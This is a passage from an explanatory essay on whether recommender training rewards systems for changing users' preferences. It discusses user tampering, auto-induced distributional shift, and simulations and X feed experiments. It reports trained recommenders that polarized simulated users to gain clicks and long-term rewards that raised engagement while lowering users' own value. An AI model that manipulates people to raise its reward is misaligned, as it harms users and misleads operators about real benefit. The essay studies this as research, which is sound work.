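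There is little evidence that stated goals improve recommendations. The students' comments about Pulse support the idea, but they came from a small group of early testers, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (Ou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the assistant's role. Its system, RecPilot, replaces the usual list of products with a written report. RecPilot simulates how a shopper would explore the catalogue, then compares the most promising products on what the shopper seems to care about. It predicted shoppers' behaviour up to 52% better than earlier methods on one measure. In 77% of comparisons with the best alternative, its reports were better at suggesting products beyond the obvious matches.

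RecPilot, however, infers those concerns from past clicks and purchases, without being told what the shopper wants. Its training rewards simulated shopping trips that end with the product the person really bought, so a purchase she later regretted would count as a success. Ou and colleagues also praise the reports as "highly persuasive". A persuasive report could save an afternoon of comparing products for a shopper who has asked for help choosing a tent. But if she had told the assistant that she was trying to spend less, she would need to know whether the report was persuading her to buy the tent or to borrow one.

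## Whether training rewards a recommender for changing its users

A persuasive recommendation can change what someone buys, and years of daily recommendations may also change what she wants. If that change makes her easier to predict or please, it raises the system's score, and training may then make the recommendations that caused the change more common.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, illustrate the problem with a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions improve or because the readers become more predictable. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience with simpler tastes. Repeated exposure may also change what the remaining readers click on.

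Training can favour a recommendation because of its effect on the user, even if the system has no intention of changing anyone. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a precise test for this. It compares the policy that training produces with the one the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things, the trained policy exploits its influence over users, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. Nobody can run this comparison on a real platform, but it is easy to apply in theory.

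### A two-day example

Suppose a recommender shows the woman who repairs bicycles one video today and one tomorrow. A repair clip would hold her for 6 minutes on either day and leave her tastes as they are. The first episode of a serial would hold her for only 4 minutes today, but it ends on a cliffhanger, and she would watch the second episode for 12 minutes tomorrow. (The numbers are invented.)

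| Shown today | Minutes today | Minutes from the best video tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair clip | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First episode | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the reward is the time she spends on each video, training favours the repair clip today, by 6 minutes to 4. Tomorrow's 12 minutes still count, but all the credit goes to the second episode, because she is watching that one, and none goes to the first.

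If the reward for today's choice includes tomorrow's minutes, the serial has the higher reward, 16 to 12. Engineers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The serial's reward is then higher whenever 4 + 12γ > 6 + 6γ, which is true for any γ above 1/3.

Now suppose the first episode had no effect on what she wanted. She would watch tomorrow's best video for 6 minutes whatever she had seen today, so the total would be 10 minutes with the serial and 12 with the repair clip. The short-term reward passes the test, but the longer-term reward fails because it favours the serial only because the serial changes her.

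Failing the test does not prove harm. A slow first lesson in building wheels might hold her for 4 minutes and make the second lesson worth 12, and the reward would be identical. A recommender that passes may still be unsafe. If the serial's first episode held her for 7 minutes today, a short-term reward would favour it too, and she would change just as much. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not necessarily prevent it.

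### What the published rewards give credit for

Most of the generative recommenders described so far pass the test, at least as their engineers have described them.

| Kuaishou system | What the reward measures | Credit for changing the user |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, June 2025 | Predicted response to one video | None |
| OneRec-V2 | Actual response to one video | None |
| OneRec, February 2025 | Predicted response to a whole session | Within the session |
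| Notifications | Response to each video watched after a tap | None beyond that video |

OneRec-V2's reward slightly discourages lasting change in users, because it ranks how long a user plays a video against her own earlier viewing. If a serial made her watch everything for longer, her later views would soon be ranked against those longer ones.

A reward for a whole session can credit a recommender for briefly changing its user. The first OneRec received one score for several videos, so it could be rewarded for opening with a video that left someone wanting more and kept her watching the rest for longer. This was possible only if the effect appeared within minutes and the reward model had learned it from the logs.

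Kuaishou's notification reward covers what people watch after they tap a notification, but it compares each video's score with the session's average. If a notification made someone more inclined to watch any video, every score would rise and the comparison would cancel the increase.

Training probably rewards some other recommenders more clearly for changing their users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes training for long-term engagement as a growing trend and cites work on reinforcement learning by YouTube and Meta. The problem therefore predates generative recommenders, whose published rewards are mostly shorter-term. That may change, since Kuaishou's engineers acknowledge that OneRec-V2 does not yet optimize long-term value directly.

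### How change can pay without a long-term reward

Companies constantly retrain recommenders on responses to the recommenders' own choices, and this can change people even if the reward covers only one video.

Suppose a viewer would choose cycling videos over cooking videos 55% of the time. A recommender that selects for engagement tends to show a viewer's favourite subject more often than she would choose it. Say this one squares the two shares and rescales them to total 100%, so 60% of the videos she sees are about cycling. Her interest then moves halfway towards what she has seen, and engineers retrain the model on her new behaviour. After five rounds, her interest in cycling has reached 80%. It would have stayed at 55% if the recommender had shown the two subjects in proportion to her interest.

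No step in this loop rewards the system for changing the user's preferences. The loop requires only that the system amplify her preferences and that those preferences follow what she sees. Yandex's Sona typically learns from new listening within 45 minutes, so it could complete many rounds quickly, but experiments are needed to measure how far people's tastes follow their exposure.

Krueger and colleagues studied a less obvious route, in which a second process selects among trained models. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 points a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should have defected.

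Agents trained separately defected. The researchers then trained whole populations, and at intervals replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. An agent that had happened to cooperate earlier was by then receiving the benefits, so it scored well and was copied. Cooperation often took over, although every agent still trained only on the current round. Larger populations and more frequent selection made this more likely.

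The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Each article shown at the top raised readers' interest in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders by accuracy produced better predictions sooner but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased the drift among those that were right more than 60% of the time and reduced it among weaker ones. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that selection can exploit such drift, but not how much occurs in reality.

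Companies make a similar selection by hand. Kuaishou's engineers train versions of OneRec on short-term rewards, then compare them on App Stay Time and seven-day lifetime. A version that happened to form habits in users could win the comparison and become the starting point for the next round. This selection is much weaker than training, because choosing the best of eight versions provides only three bits of information, however many people took part. A one-week test also leaves little time for a habit to form.

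As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the models among copies of the environment, so that each model dealt with the results of another model's choices. This removed most of the effect in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. A platform could try something similar by moving users to a different version of its recommender every day, but then it couldn't measure the lasting benefits of any version.

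The researchers got another result without selecting among models. They used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and again rewarded only the current round. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the high rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. A recommender could make the same mistake if it credited a new episode of a serial for interest that earlier episodes had created. But the agent had no record of its previous action, whereas a sequence model receives the user's history and can attribute her response to that, so long histories should make this particular error less likely.

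### What long-term rewards did in simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that the learning methods in the news simulation did not represent those in current recommenders. They tested Q-learning with a reward that covered 30 consecutive recommendations. At each step, the system chose an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned a reward if the simulated user clicked. Drawing on studies of polarization, they designed the simulation so that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

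The trained system treated left-wing users in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the time, it tried centrist and left-wing articles and so learned what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. After that, it recommended left-wing articles to a user who had become more partisan. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist user did not respond to such treatment, and the system recommended what that user already preferred.

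A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose the recommender instead showed ten right-wing articles first, and these raised the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to 75%, the maximum the researchers allowed. The ten right-wing articles would get 1 click on average and the twenty left-wing articles that followed would get 15, for a total of 16.

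In the actual simulation, the advantage of manipulation was smaller. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. The similar rewards also mean that a company might lose little by avoiding manipulation. The simulation had only five kinds of user in training and three news sources, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe it as highly abstracted.

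Carroll and colleagues compared short-term and long-term rewards. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy easily, given what it had been showing them. With some preferences, users' choices were also more predictable, which allowed higher engagement. The researchers then asked how much users would have valued the same recommendations with their initial preferences, or with those they would have developed under random recommendations. They treated the second set as a rough stand-in for natural change.

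| Training | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced 31% more engagement than short-term training, but the recommendations had no value or negative value when judged by the users' other preferences. Judged by engagement alone, long-term training would have looked like a success. The short-term recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

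In the last two rows, the training objective also rewards what users would value under their other preferences. This is rather like a KL penalty, but it limits changes in the user instead of the model. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unrestrained long-term recommender, but only 8% lower than with the short-term one.

A platform can't observe people's preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model of users on simulated logs and used it to evaluate recommenders in advance. The model overestimated the unpenalized long-term recommender but still ranked it below the penalized one.

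Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would exploit its influence on users, and they note that real settings may differ. Their penalty would also discourage good changes, such as a new interest in wheel building. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this work progress but argue that researchers still need a better way to separate changes a recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway. They suggest using long-term rewards only for the parts of a system that represent other groups, such as creators, and short-term rewards for the part that represents the user.

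### What ranking does to people

Field experiments can show whether a recommender changes people, but not whether training rewarded it for doing so. The strongest so far are about Twitter (now X).

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's recommender, a conventional model that predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected two lists for each of 806 American users: the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets without being told which list each came from.

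The engagement ranking showed readers tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards their political opponents (0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). They were slightly more likely to want the ranked tweets overall (0.06), but less likely to want the political ones (0.18). The gap between engagement and what people say they want was therefore specific to political tweets, and an average over the whole feed would have hidden it.

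These were reactions to individual tweets at one moment. The best evidence on lasting effects comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks.

Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an overall index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take an average participant to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it did not move their views back. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty, hostility between parties or wellbeing.

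The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Among those who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off. This may also be why an earlier study found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 election.

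Follows also reveal a weakness in the two-day test. A follow is an immediate response, and Kuaishou has rewarded it in both OneRec and its notification system, but a follow changes what a person sees for months. A recommender rewarded for follows can therefore pass the test, and training can still push it towards making lasting changes to people's feeds.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of one type of content instead of the whole algorithm in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension for a 10-day experiment. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down in users' X feeds. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder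 towards the other party and seeing fewer made them feel warmer, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from the algorithm as a whole. Piccardi and colleagues plausibly suggest that switching to a chronological feed has a more diffuse effect because it changes many things at once. Together, the experiments show that ranking can change people within days or weeks, and that the average effects are modest. In all of them, the feed came from X's own ranking of existing posts, and none tested a system that generates item codes or trains on a reward model.

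Nobody appears to have published a study, in simulation or with real users, that compares a generative recommender with a cascade on wellbeing, regret or the drift of people's interests. On diversity, companies have published only their own measures of what they recommended or what people watched. These results are mixed. For example, Spotify's listeners found new podcasts, but views of new videos fell when OneRec-V2 handled every request.

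The design of the 2023 experiment on X would suit this question well. Kuaishou could randomly assign people to OneRec or a cascade for two months, then give both groups the same feed and see whether their interests still differed. Both systems would need to optimize the same target, because otherwise any difference could come from either the model or the target.

### The case for a longer view

In the HSTU paper, Zhai and colleagues expect sequence models to make recommenders more private because these models rely on fewer hand-designed features. They also believe that tracing long-term outcomes back to individual recommendations would "better align incentives of platforms with user values". Their experiments don't test either claim.

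The argument is reasonable, because a short-term reward gives a useful first lesson in wheel building no more credit than any other 4-minute video. But connecting later outcomes to earlier recommendations is also what allows training to favour the serial, depending on which outcome the company chooses.

A complete history doesn't establish cause and effect either. People who watch bicycle repair lessons may return more often because they own bicycles, not because the lessons helped. A model can learn from the history that watching the lessons and returning go together, but to find out whether one causes the other, the company would have to vary some recommendations at random.

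### Training on what people say they want

A company could use people's stated preferences as the outcome, but it seldom has many of them, whether from surveys or from buttons such as "Do not recommend". None of the generative recommenders described earlier trains on survey answers, according to their published descriptions.

Milli and colleagues describe several attempts to work around this. An earlier method by Milli and others optimizes passive engagement only as far as it agrees with users' stated preferences and helps predict them. Another, by Agarwal and colleagues, uses the timing of users' return visits to estimate whether recommendations serve their considered preferences. However, return visits come after the recommendations, so this method could also reward a system for forming habits in users.

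A generative recommender with a separate reward model would be fairly easy to adapt. Kuaishou could train the reward model to predict survey answers instead of likes and long views, and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The policy could still exploit errors in the predictions, and there might be more errors because the reward model would have few answers to learn from.

Milli and colleagues approximated such a feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, these tweets were less angry and less partisan, and readers felt happier. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. The selected tweets showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

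People may want to hear from their own side. Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on Facebook for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people's own group. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not favour the reader's own side more. They had only 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so results might differ on a platform with millions of posts.

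Surveys also don't settle whether a person's earlier or current preferences should count when the recommender has changed her. Krueger and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by making people easier to satisfy. Someone who has spent three months with the serial may sincerely say that she wants more of it. A company could ask users at the start what they want their viewing to be like in three months, ask again at the end, and examine the cases where the answers differ.
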